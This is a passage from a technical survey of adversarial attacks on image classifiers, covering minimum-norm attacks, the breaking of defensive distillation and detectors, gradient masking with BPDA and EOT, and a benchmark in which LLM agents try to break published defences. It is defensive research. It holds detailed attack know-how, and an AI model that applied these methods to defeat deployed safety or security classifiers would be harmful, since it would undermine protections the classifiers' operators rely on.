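The first gradient points mostly towards the first pixel, and a straight line in that direction would reach the boundary at a distance of 1.18. But the second pixel affects the score more as it gets brighter, so later gradients turn the change towards it. By step 4, DDN has found an adversarial example at a distance of 0.995, while the minimum is 0.961. Step 5 shrinks the change too far, so $\varepsilon$ grows again. Once successes and failures alternate, each pair of steps multiplies $\varepsilon$ by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the search becomes much finer.

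With 100 steps, DDN's mean distortion on MNIST was 1.46, compared with 1.40 for the full Carlini-Wagner search. DDN's distortion was smaller on CIFAR-10 (0.150 against 0.154) and on ImageNet (0.38 against 0.47). It took 10 minutes to attack 1,000 ImageNet images, while the Carlini-Wagner search took 35 hours. The ImageNet result may slightly overstate DDN's advantage in distortion. Rony had ported the older attack to a different software framework, and Carlini and Wagner had reported 0.32 for the same network, though on other images.

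DDN was fast enough to use in adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 model that Rony trained with it kept 67.6% accuracy under L2 changes of up to 0.5, compared with 56.1% for the model from Mądry's group. The test favoured the DDN-trained model, because Mądry's group had trained its model against L∞ changes.

### FMN: the same idea for four norms

Stretching every change to length $\varepsilon$ works for L2 but makes exploration harder under other norms, especially sparse ones. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats $\varepsilon$ as an upper limit. Its attack, FMN, works for L0, L1, L2 and L∞, and shrinks only changes larger than $\varepsilon$. Under L0, it keeps the $\varepsilon$ largest components of the change and resets the others to zero.

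FMN also replaces cross-entropy with the true class's lead in logits, $L$, and uses it to estimate how far away the boundary is. Until the first success, it sets

$$\varepsilon_k=\|\delta_{k-1}\|_p+\frac{L(x+\delta_{k-1})}{\|\nabla L(x+\delta_{k-1})\|_q}$$

where $q$ belongs to the dual norm. For the linear two-pixel classifier from earlier, this gives the exact minimum at once under L1, L2 and L∞. For the curved classifier above, the first L2 estimate is 1.43, well over the true 0.961, but the attack only needs a limit that lets it get across.

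After finding its first adversarial example, FMN shrinks and grows $\varepsilon$ by a percentage, as DDN does, but reduces that percentage to 0.01% by the end of the run. After each successful step, it also caps $\varepsilon$ at the smallest adversarial distance found so far.

On the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, FMN's median L1 distortion after 1,000 forward passes was 3.04, compared with 3.75 for the next best attack. Under L2, the medians were much closer, at 0.61 and 0.63. For these results, every attack was tuned separately for each image. With one setting for the whole dataset, FMN changed a median of 11 values under L0, while the only other L0 attack in the comparison changed 28. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that FMN only matches other attacks under L2 and L∞, particularly on robust models with noisy or flat gradients.

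Tuning still matters even without a $c$ to search for. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) makes FMN's loss, step-size schedule and update rule each replaceable with alternatives. Its successor, *HO-FMN* (2024), also starts with $\varepsilon=\infty$, so the attack can initially search without a distortion limit.

### FAB: projecting onto the boundary

DeepFool approximates the decision boundary by a plane, moves to that plane, and stops as soon as the label changes. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, use the same approximation but continue searching after the label first changes. Their attack, FAB, works with the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

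At each step, FAB finds the nearest point on the plane to the current image $x_k$, and also the nearest point to the original image $x$. It then mixes the two:

$$x_{k+1}=(1-a)\,\mathrm{proj}(x_k)+a\,\mathrm{proj}(x)$$

The second term pulls the search back towards the original image, which DeepFool never does. The weight $a$ is small when the current image is close to the plane, and is at most 0.1 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests. Both projections account for the pixel limits exactly, whereas DeepFool projects without them and clips the result. The full method also steps slightly past the plane, by 5% in those tests, to make sure it crosses the boundary.

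When the label changes, FAB moves the image 10% of the way back to the original and continues from there. For the earlier one-pixel score $1-4s-5s^2$, whose boundary is at 0.2, DeepFool jumps to 0.25 and stops. FAB moves back to 0.225 and draws a new tangent, which crosses zero at 0.2005 (leaving out the 5% overshoot), so one extra step removes nearly all of the error.

Like the DLR loss, FAB is unaffected by the scale of the logits, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that made PGD ineffective against the model by Pang and colleagues. When Croce and Hein divided that model's logits by a million to counter this problem, accuracy under PGD fell from 90.2% to 12.9% or 2.5%, depending on the step size. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling.

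Across 30 combinations of model and $\varepsilon$ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FAB reduced average accuracy under L1 to 29.5%, compared with 35.8% for the next best attack. Under L∞, FAB was only slightly stronger than PGD, and on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, PGD was slightly stronger under both L2 and L∞. FAB's main drawback is that it needs a gradient for every class in every step. For data with 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein recommend the targeted version used in AutoAttack, which considers one rival class at a time.

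### Brendel-Bethge: walking along the boundary

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the model already puts in a different class from the original, such as another photograph from the dataset. A binary search between the two images finds a point on the decision boundary. The attack then follows the boundary towards the original.

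Let $h(x_k)$ be the true class's lead at the current image and $b$ its gradient. Each step $u$ solves a small optimisation problem of its own:

$$\min_u\ \|x_k+u-x\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad b\cdot u=-h(x_k),\quad \|u\|_2^2\le r,\quad x_k+u\in[0,1]^n$$

The first constraint puts the new image back on the boundary, as far as a linear approximation can. The second limits the step to a region where this approximation should hold. (The published constraint lacks the minus sign, which would double the lead instead of removing it.)

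On the linear two-pixel classifier, suppose the original image is (0.5, 0.5) and the starting image is (0, 0.5). The binary search stops near (0.167, 0.5), at a distance of 0.333 from the original. If each step can be at most 0.1 long, the next three images are 0.260, 0.211 and 0.200 from the original, and the last of these is the minimum distance.

This route helps when gradients near the original image are useless, because the attack does not use them. On the MNIST model from Mądry's group, its median L2 distortion was 1.15, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 3.24 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. On the same group's CIFAR-10 model, the three attacks were almost level, at 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75. The attack covers L0, L1, L2 and L∞, and Brendel and colleagues found the largest gains under L0 and L1.

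These numbers don't reflect how hard the attack is to use. Solving the small optimisation problem takes time, and in Pintor's L∞ tests on CIFAR-10 each query took about twice as long as with FMN. The next group to test the attack left it out of their comparison because the official code kept crashing.

### ALMA: a weight that adjusts itself

DDN, FMN and FAB rely on projections that exist for simple norms. Perceptual distances like LPIPS have no such projection, so a penalty remains the natural choice. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) keeps the penalty but lets its weight change during the run. The resulting attack, ALMA, works with any distance $D$ that has a usable gradient. The paper tests it with L1, L2, LPIPS and CIEDE2000, a measure of visible colour difference.

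ALMA takes gradient steps on

$$D(x',x)+P\big(h(x'),\rho,\mu\big)$$

where $h$ is the DLR loss with its sign reversed, so it is positive while the label is right. The weight $\mu$ is called the multiplier, and $\rho$ sets how sharply the penalty $P$ bends:

$$P(h,\rho,\mu)=\begin{cases}\mu h+\mu\rho h^2+\tfrac16\rho^2h^3 & h\ge 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{\mu h}{1-\rho h} & h<0\end{cases}$$

Every step also updates the multiplier, using the slope of the penalty at the current image:

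$$\hat\mu=\frac{\partial P}{\partial h}\big(h(x'),\rho,\mu\big),\qquad \mu\leftarrow 0.9\,\mu+0.1\,\hat\mu$$

Both $\mu$ and $\rho$ start at 1. If the model predicts the right label with $h=0.5$, the slope is 2.125 and $\mu$ rises to 1.11. If it predicts a wrong label with $h=-0.5$, the slope is 0.44 and $\mu$ falls to 0.94. The distance term therefore gains influence once the attack has succeeded. If ten steps pass without an adversarial example or much progress towards one, ALMA multiplies $\rho$ by 1.2.

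A fixed $c$ cannot adapt to the image in this way. For the linear two-pixel classifier with squared L2 distance, the right weight was 0.08, and multiplying the score by 10 would change it to 0.008. If $h$ is the score itself, ALMA's updates would move the weight toward the right value in either case, without a new search.

With a squared hinge penalty, the attack stops short of the boundary for every finite $c$. The multiplier also fixes this problem, because ALMA's penalty still has slope $\mu$ at the boundary, so a finite weight can keep the image there.

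On one MNIST image, averaging old and new values of $\mu$ reduced the final L2 distortion from 2.13 to 1.71. Without averaging, $\mu$ kept spiking.

Rony and colleagues compared L2 attacks on three CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models. The table gives median distortions and the number of forward and backward passes per image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: distortion | Passes | ImageNet: distortion | Passes |
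|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.40 | 156,160 | 0.57 | 134,955 |
| DDN | 0.42 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| FAB | 0.41 | 12,001 | 0.35 | 27,010 |
| FMN | 0.40 | 2,000 | 0.36 | 2,000 |
| ALMA | 0.38 | 2,000 | 0.35 | 2,000 |

The differences in distortion on CIFAR-10 are small compared with the roughly 80-fold reduction in passes. With 1,000 steps, ALMA succeeded on every image. This reliability came with larger distortions under L1 on ImageNet, where its median was 12.1, compared with 7.6 for FMN, which failed on 6% of images. For LPIPS on CIFAR-10, a Carlini-Wagner search found smaller distortions than ALMA (0.0047 against 0.0060) but needed more than six times as many passes.

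### PDPGD: a game between two players

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, also update the change and the weight together, and describe this as a game. One player picks the change $\delta$ to make the weighted sum small. The other raises the weight $\lambda$ to punish the first for leaving the label right. In its basic textbook form, such a scheme alternates two updates:

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{prox}_{\eta\|\cdot\|}\big(\delta-\eta\lambda\nabla\ell(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\beta\,m(x+\delta)\big)$$

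Here $m$ is the true class's lead in logits, $\ell=\ln(1+e^{m})$ is a smooth loss that falls as $m$ falls, and $\eta$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. Matyasko and Chau refine this by giving each player a separate objective. As in ALMA, the weight grows while the attack is failing and shrinks after it succeeds, unlike a fixed $c$.

The proximal step, prox, reduces the norm without differentiating it. It finds a point with a small norm that is still close to where the gradient step ended. For L1 with $\eta=0.05$, it moves each entry 0.05 closer to zero, stopping at zero, so (0.12, −0.03) becomes (0.07, 0). This helps with norms whose gradients are hard to use or uninformative, such as the L∞ distance, which left Carlini and Wagner's first attempt stuck between two solutions. PDPGD works with L0, L1, L2 and L∞, and under L0 it can count whole pixels rather than individual colour values.

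A search using a plain Lagrangian can fail to settle on the right answer. In the earlier example of minimising $\cos x$, no weight made the right answer a minimum, so a changing weight could send the search back and forth between the two ends. ALMA's curved penalty removes this problem once $\rho$ is large enough. Still, Matyasko and Chau report that PDPGD beat the leading attacks of the time under all four norms on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

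### σ-zero: a smooth way to count pixels

The L0 distance has remained the hardest to minimise. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth stand-in that has a useful gradient:

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},\qquad \sigma=0.001$$

A change of 0.2 counts as 0.976, a change of 0.1 as 0.909 and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09. The four-pixel change (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2) from the first section totals 2.86, and the true count is 3.

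The attack minimises the logit margin plus $\hat\ell_0/n$. Once the label is wrong, the margin term stays at zero and the attack reduces only the count $\hat\ell_0$. If the label becomes right again, the margin term rises above zero. Because the margin term switches off and on in this way, the attack doesn't need a weight $c$ to balance the two terms.

Minimising the stand-in tends to leave many tiny changes, each of which adds 1 to the real L0 distance. σ-zero therefore resets all changes smaller than a threshold $\tau$ to zero after every step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises a little whenever the image fools the model and falls a little whenever it doesn't. These adjustments start at 0.01 and shrink along with the step size.

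Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on 18 models with the same settings. They report that it succeeded more often, changed fewer values and ran faster than all the competing sparse attacks, including FMN, PDPGD and Brendel-Bethge. They treated the three colour values of a pixel as separate inputs, so their L0 distances are not directly comparable with Carlini and Wagner's.

### Do L1 attacks need a few large changes?

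L1 attacks also tend to change a few values by a lot. This is optimal for a linear classifier, but spreading the change over more values may not increase the total much. On the linear two-pixel classifier, the best L1 change lowers the second pixel by 0.25. If no pixel may change by more than 0.2, the first must also change by 0.067, and the total rises only to 0.267.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested this on real networks. They limited the total L1 change to 4 on CIFAR images and 20 on ImageNet, then capped how much any single colour value could change. They ran L1 versions of APGD and FMN, and SLIDE, a PGD variant that changes only the values with the largest gradients in each step.

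In all 18 combinations of attack and ordinary model, the attack kept at least 95% of its success rate under some cap of 32/255 or lower on the change to any single value. At the tightest cap that met this standard, the largest single change fell by a median of 80%, and the change was spread over nearly three times as many values. On an ImageNet network, APGD succeeded on 89% of images without a cap and on 85% with a cap of 4/255.

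An attack has to apply the cap on pixel changes during the search. FMN succeeded on 4% of CIFAR-10 images when Shirian and colleagues clipped its large changes after the search, and on 92% when they projected onto the capped region at every step, because the attack could then make up for the capped changes by altering other pixels.

Some of the success retained under a cap reflects weak uncapped attacks. On one ImageNet model, adding a cap of 32/255 raised APGD's success rate from 63.5% to 78.8%. Every change allowed under the cap was also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed many adversarial examples. On another model, running APGD five times instead of once halved a similar gap.

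Results were mixed for adversarially trained models. On two models trained against L∞ changes, APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap, while SLIDE's loss stayed within 5% at caps of 64/255 and 4/255. These models are trained to resist small changes spread over the whole image, which may be why APGD needs large changes against them. Concentrating the changes seems mostly unnecessary against ordinary networks, but this may not hold for defended ones.

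### Solvers since 2025

*MiniFool* (2025) presents an attack for physics data that weights each squared change by the uncertainty of the measurement, so it penalises the same change more heavily when the measurement is more precise. The attack is not designed for speed. It uses a general-purpose minimiser and is slower than many others.

Scionis and colleagues instead combined existing minimum-norm attacks and kept the smallest distortion found for each image. They allowed each attack up to 1,000 queries, but their procedure gave some only 100 or 200 because further steps rarely improved the result.

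## Why can a defence withstand one attack and fall to the next?

A defence can stop an attack by removing the adversarial examples near an image, or by disabling the method the attack uses to find them. The attack fails either way, so its failure alone doesn't show which happened. Defensive distillation, a well-documented early case, disabled the attacks of its time but left the adversarial examples in place.

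### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique for compressing models, in which a small network learns to copy the output probabilities of a large one. In their version both networks have the same architecture, and the aim is to make the second less sensitive to small changes in its input. Both networks divide their logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before softmax:

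$$F(x)_i=\frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The cat picture from the first section, with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, has probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099 at temperature 1, and of 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at temperature 100. Training and use follow four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at temperature $T$.
2. Run it on every training image, still at temperature $T$, and keep its probabilities as "soft labels".
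3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

A soft label holds more information than an ordinary one. A badly written 7 might get a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", from which the second network can learn that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues expected the extra information to keep the network from fitting individual training images too closely.

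They tested the defence with JSMA, which greedily changes a few pixels at a time. They let it change up to 112 input values and ran it on 100 images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for every image. The table gives the attack's success rate.

| Temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
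| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also resisted FGSM.

Distillation at temperature 100 raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with a mean gradient below $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother network. They suggested that training at a high temperature makes the network less sensitive, and that it stays less sensitive when the temperature returns to 1. They showed that the derivative of softmax shrinks as the temperature $T$ grows if the logits stay fixed, but the logits change during training.

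### Why the old attacks failed

A network trained with its logits divided by 100 can still reach confident probabilities by making the logits about 100 times larger. Step 4 then removes the division, so the large logits go straight into softmax. Carlini and Wagner measured the average L1 norm of the logits at 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at temperature 100.

This has the same effect as multiplying the cat picture's logits by 1,000 in the earlier PGD example. The gradient of the cross-entropy usually rounds to zero, although the logits still change when the pixels do.

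This explains why L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities all failed. L-BFGS worked again once Carlini and Wagner gave it their margin loss, and they note that dividing the logits by $T$ would also fix it. The version of JSMA that uses logits failed for a different reason. It treats changes in all logits as equally important, so it may leave a pixel unchanged even though altering it would raise the target's logit by 10, because the change would also raise the logit of a class that has no chance of being predicted by 15. Dividing the logits by $T$ should restore FGSM's gradients too, but the attack still failed against distillation, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

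Carlini and Wagner had first broken the defence in July 2016, the same month as the favourable FGSM report. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they scaled down the inputs to softmax and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack produced the chosen misclassification on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. JSMA's published figures on undefended MNIST networks were a 97% success rate and about 4% of pixels changed.

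Their later L0, L2 and L∞ attacks, which use logits throughout, succeeded on every image at temperature 100. The table compares the mean distortions for random targets with those on ordinary networks.

| Attack | MNIST: ordinary | Distilled | CIFAR-10: ordinary | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distortions rose by about 80%. Even so, an L2 distortion of 0.60, if spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by less than three brightness steps.

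They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as in the original study, but the mean distortion of the L2 attack hardly varied with temperature (correlation −0.05).

### The transfer test

Carlini and Wagner broke distillation a second time without using the defended network's gradients. Adversarial examples for one model often fool another, so an attacker can compute them on an undefended surrogate model and try them on the defended one. The chance of success depends on $\kappa$, the constant that sets how confident the misclassification must be.

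The transfer success rate between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half the data, rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at $\kappa=20$. When the second network was distilled, the rate reached 100% only at $\kappa=40$, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it.

Carlini and Wagner asked designers of future defences to run two tests. The first is to attack the defended model itself with powerful methods, including their L2 attack. The second is the transfer test with high-confidence examples, which works even if a defence blocks gradients completely. They argue that a robust defence must stop transfer, because otherwise an attacker could create adversarial examples on an easier model and use them against the defended one.

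A transfer test is much more informative when the examples transfer than when they don't, because a failure may only mean that the surrogate is too different from the defended model, even with the same architecture. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) write that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

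### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples because classifying them correctly had proved hard. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. One did not know that a detector existed, another knew everything about it, and the third knew how it worked but had to train a surrogate.

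Six of the ten defences were already much less effective than their designers believed when the first attacker used the ordinary L2 attack. A detector that takes the classifier's inner layers as input had caught 99% of examples made with FGSM or JSMA, but it caught 81% of those made with the L2 attack and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

Other detectors fell only to an attacker who included them in the loss. Gong and colleagues had trained a second network whose output $D$ is positive for images it considers adversarial. It caught 98% of MNIST examples from an attacker who ignored it. Carlini and Wagner joined the two networks into one classifier with an extra class, "adversarial", and gave that class the logit

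$$(D(x)+1)\cdot\max_i Z(x)_i$$

If the largest ordinary logit is 4 and $D$ is 0.2, the extra class has a logit of 4.8, so the joined model predicts the extra class. If $D$ is −0.2, the extra class has a logit of 3.2, so the model predicts an ordinary class. An attack that makes the joined model predict a wrong ordinary class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. This attack succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of 2.31, compared with 2.05 on the unprotected network.

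A detector by Feinman and colleagues still caught 60% of attacks that used the same construction. It runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and rejects an image if the predictions vary too much. It measures this variation using probabilities rather than logits, so the measure changes too much in size during the search for any single weight $c$ to work. Carlini and Wagner then fixed several random versions of the network and added up the margin loss on each. An image that fools all of them also gives steady predictions, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time.

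If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first loss, they would have greatly overestimated the detector's protection. It was still the best of the ten, and the only one they say they did not completely break. The mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10, where the changes remained invisible.

Several detectors relied on properties specific to MNIST. One looked for unusual activity in the statistical components that vary least between images. On MNIST, these correspond mostly to border pixels, which are almost always black in real digits but slightly grey in adversarial examples. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Another detector checked whether the network's internal features resembled those of training images in the predicted class. It raised the distortion an attack needed to 3.81 on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples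 looked more typical than the original images.

Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend testing on more than MNIST, reporting false alarms as well as detections, and attacking with full knowledge of the detector. They also ask researchers to release their code, because they had to write their own versions of seven of the ten detectors.

### Gradient masking and its remedies

Distillation is an example of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They distinguish three kinds of masking.

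Shattered gradients arise when part of the defence has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before classification. The earlier two-pixel classifier, $g(x)=3x_1+4x_2-2.5$, gives the image (0.5, 0.5) a score of 1. Rounding removes any tiny change to either pixel, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack leaves the image unchanged.

An attacker can get around this by running the defence normally on the forward pass and, on the backward pass, replacing any part that lacks a useful gradient with a differentiable stand-in. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For rounding, the stand-in can be the identity function, because the rounded image is close to the original. The gradient of the score is then (3, 4), and an FGSM step with $\varepsilon=0.15$ lowers both pixels to 0.35. The defence rounds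 them to 0.25, the score falls to −0.75, and the label is wrong. Rounding reduces robustness in this example, lowering the smallest successful L∞ change from 0.143 to just over 0.125.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, such as resizing each image by a random amount. The gradient for one random choice may not help with the next. An attack can instead average over $k$ random transformations $t_j$ at every step:

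$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The paper that introduced the random-resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times it was tested.

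Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence repeatedly feeds its output back into itself, for example to make an image more typical. The derivative of such a long computation can shrink towards zero or grow without limit. An attack can avoid this problem by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, or by using BPDA.

| Defence | Kind of masking | Claimed accuracy | After the new attack |
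|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixels | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | Shattered, partly stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs | Shattered | – | 5% |
| Random removal of network units | Stochastic | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards likelier ones | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
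| Defense-GAN, which replaces images with generated ones | Vanishing | – | 55% |

Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. They could not disprove the claims for the other two defences, which both use adversarial training. The model from Mądry's group kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

Masking can also spoil adversarial training. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, which is lower than the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The attack used in training was too weak, so the model did not learn to resist a stronger one.

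Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no distortion limit sometimes fails.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising the distortion limit does not raise the success rate.

Each of the five signs would be impossible, or at least very surprising, if the gradient attack were working properly. For example, an attack with no limit on how much it changes an image should always succeed, because it could replace the image with one from another class. The thermometer paper reported one of these signs, since examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. A defence with none of the signs may still have masked gradients, because the list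 does not cover every case.

### Adaptive attacks

After these results, researchers increasingly tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence with full knowledge of it. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers that included such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke them all, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive tests.

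The new attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the originals, staying as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. The original evaluators had often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the defence they were testing.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many units on or off. This makes the loss jump at irregular intervals, and the gradient gives only the slope between jumps. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the overall slope from 20,000 random perturbations at each step of the attack. Accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for an ordinary network with this defence, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one.

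Another of the thirteen is a detector by Roth and colleagues that adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. Tramèr and colleagues split its test statistic into one part that is large when noise often changes the label and another that is large when the model is unusually confident. The detector could catch the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa=0$ because that attack stops at the decision boundary, where a little noise can change the label back. It could catch PGD because PGD pushes the model to abnormally high confidence.

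The adaptive attack chooses an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and copies its logits:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|Z(x')-Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The model then classifies the altered image with a normal level of confidence. These images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 10% or 17% of them, depending on its settings, compared with a claimed 71.4%. Averaging over the noise during the search reduced detection to zero. The original evaluation had also averaged over the noise, but it used the standard PGD loss, which still made the model too confident.

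### Guidelines and software faults

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind these attacks and defences, published evaluation guidelines for both designers and reviewers. They attribute many of the field's failures to the difficulty of security testing. One useful check is a plot of accuracy against distortion. Tramèr and colleagues say the lack of such a plot in the k-Winners-Take-All paper made the defence's gradient masking harder to spot.

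A defence's measured accuracy also depends on how the evaluator combines attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on 40 of 100 images, with no overlap. Reporting either attack alone gives an accuracy of 60%. Counting an image as robust only if both attacks fail gives 20%. Athalye and colleagues recommend the second method.

Some failures come from the attack software. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) separates problems with the loss, such as masked gradients, from problems with the optimisation, and pairs each with a measurable indicator and a remedy. One optimisation problem is that many attacks return the last image of the search, even if an earlier image fooled the model and the last one does not. This fault affected the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, four widely used libraries. Its indicator equals 1 when the search found an adversarial example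 but ended on an image that is not one.

AutoAttack had a related flaw because it returned the original image whenever it found no adversarial example. This does no harm when the attack is tested on the same model it was run against. In a transfer test, however, an altered image that fails on the surrogate might still fool the target, while the original almost certainly will not.

### Can a fixed test be enough?

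Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* also recommends designing adaptive attacks by hand. If Tramèr and colleagues are right, no standard test can establish that a defence works.

The 2017 detectors support this argument. One by Grosse and colleagues caught 98.5% of MNIST examples from the standard Carlini-Wagner attack, so it would have passed a fixed test based on that attack. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the model with the detector included, the detector failed every time, although the attack needed 10% more distortion. k-Winners-Take-All is a similar case. AutoAttack left one adversarially trained model of this type with 18.5% accuracy, while the adaptive attack reduced a similar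 model to 0.16%.

There is also a good case for a fixed minimum test such as AutoAttack, which needs no insight into the defence and gives reproducible results. It lowered the reported accuracy of 48 out of 49 deterministic models without any adjustment. The result of an adaptive attack depends on the skill and effort of whoever designs it, and a defence's designers have little reason to try as hard as an outsider. Almost all thirteen defences in Tramèr's study had passed adaptive tests by their own designers, so requiring an adaptive test does not guarantee a good one.

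A standard attack can rule out many weak defences with little effort, and Carlini and Wagner proposed theirs as one that designers should "at least" try. Passing it does not measure a defence's robustness, and is only a reason to continue with an adaptive attack, preferably run by someone other than the defence's designers.

This also applies to recent defences. For example, the 2026 image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning resist PGD, possibly because their gradients are masked.

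### Can AI agents break defences?

The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated dates from before AI agents could write and run their own code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested it in *AutoAdvExBench*. They filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences with short, readable code from a self-study course.

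An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a fixed L∞ limit. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if accuracy falls below half its original value. This is a looser standard than requiring the near-zero accuracies above, but a program can check it.

The researchers divided the work into four stages. The agent first had to run the defended model on an image, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and then extend the attack to PGD. The table shows for how many of the 51 research defences each model completed each stage. The first three models are from OpenAI and the last two are from Anthropic.

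| Model | Runs the defence | Makes it differentiable | FGSM works | PGD works | Average accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 72.7% |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 76.6% |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 | 63.5% |

Returning the images unchanged would have left an average accuracy of 85.8%. The best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 research defences (21%) and 13 of the 24 course exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises, but its score on the research defences is less clear because the paper reports it as 6 in some places and 9 in another.

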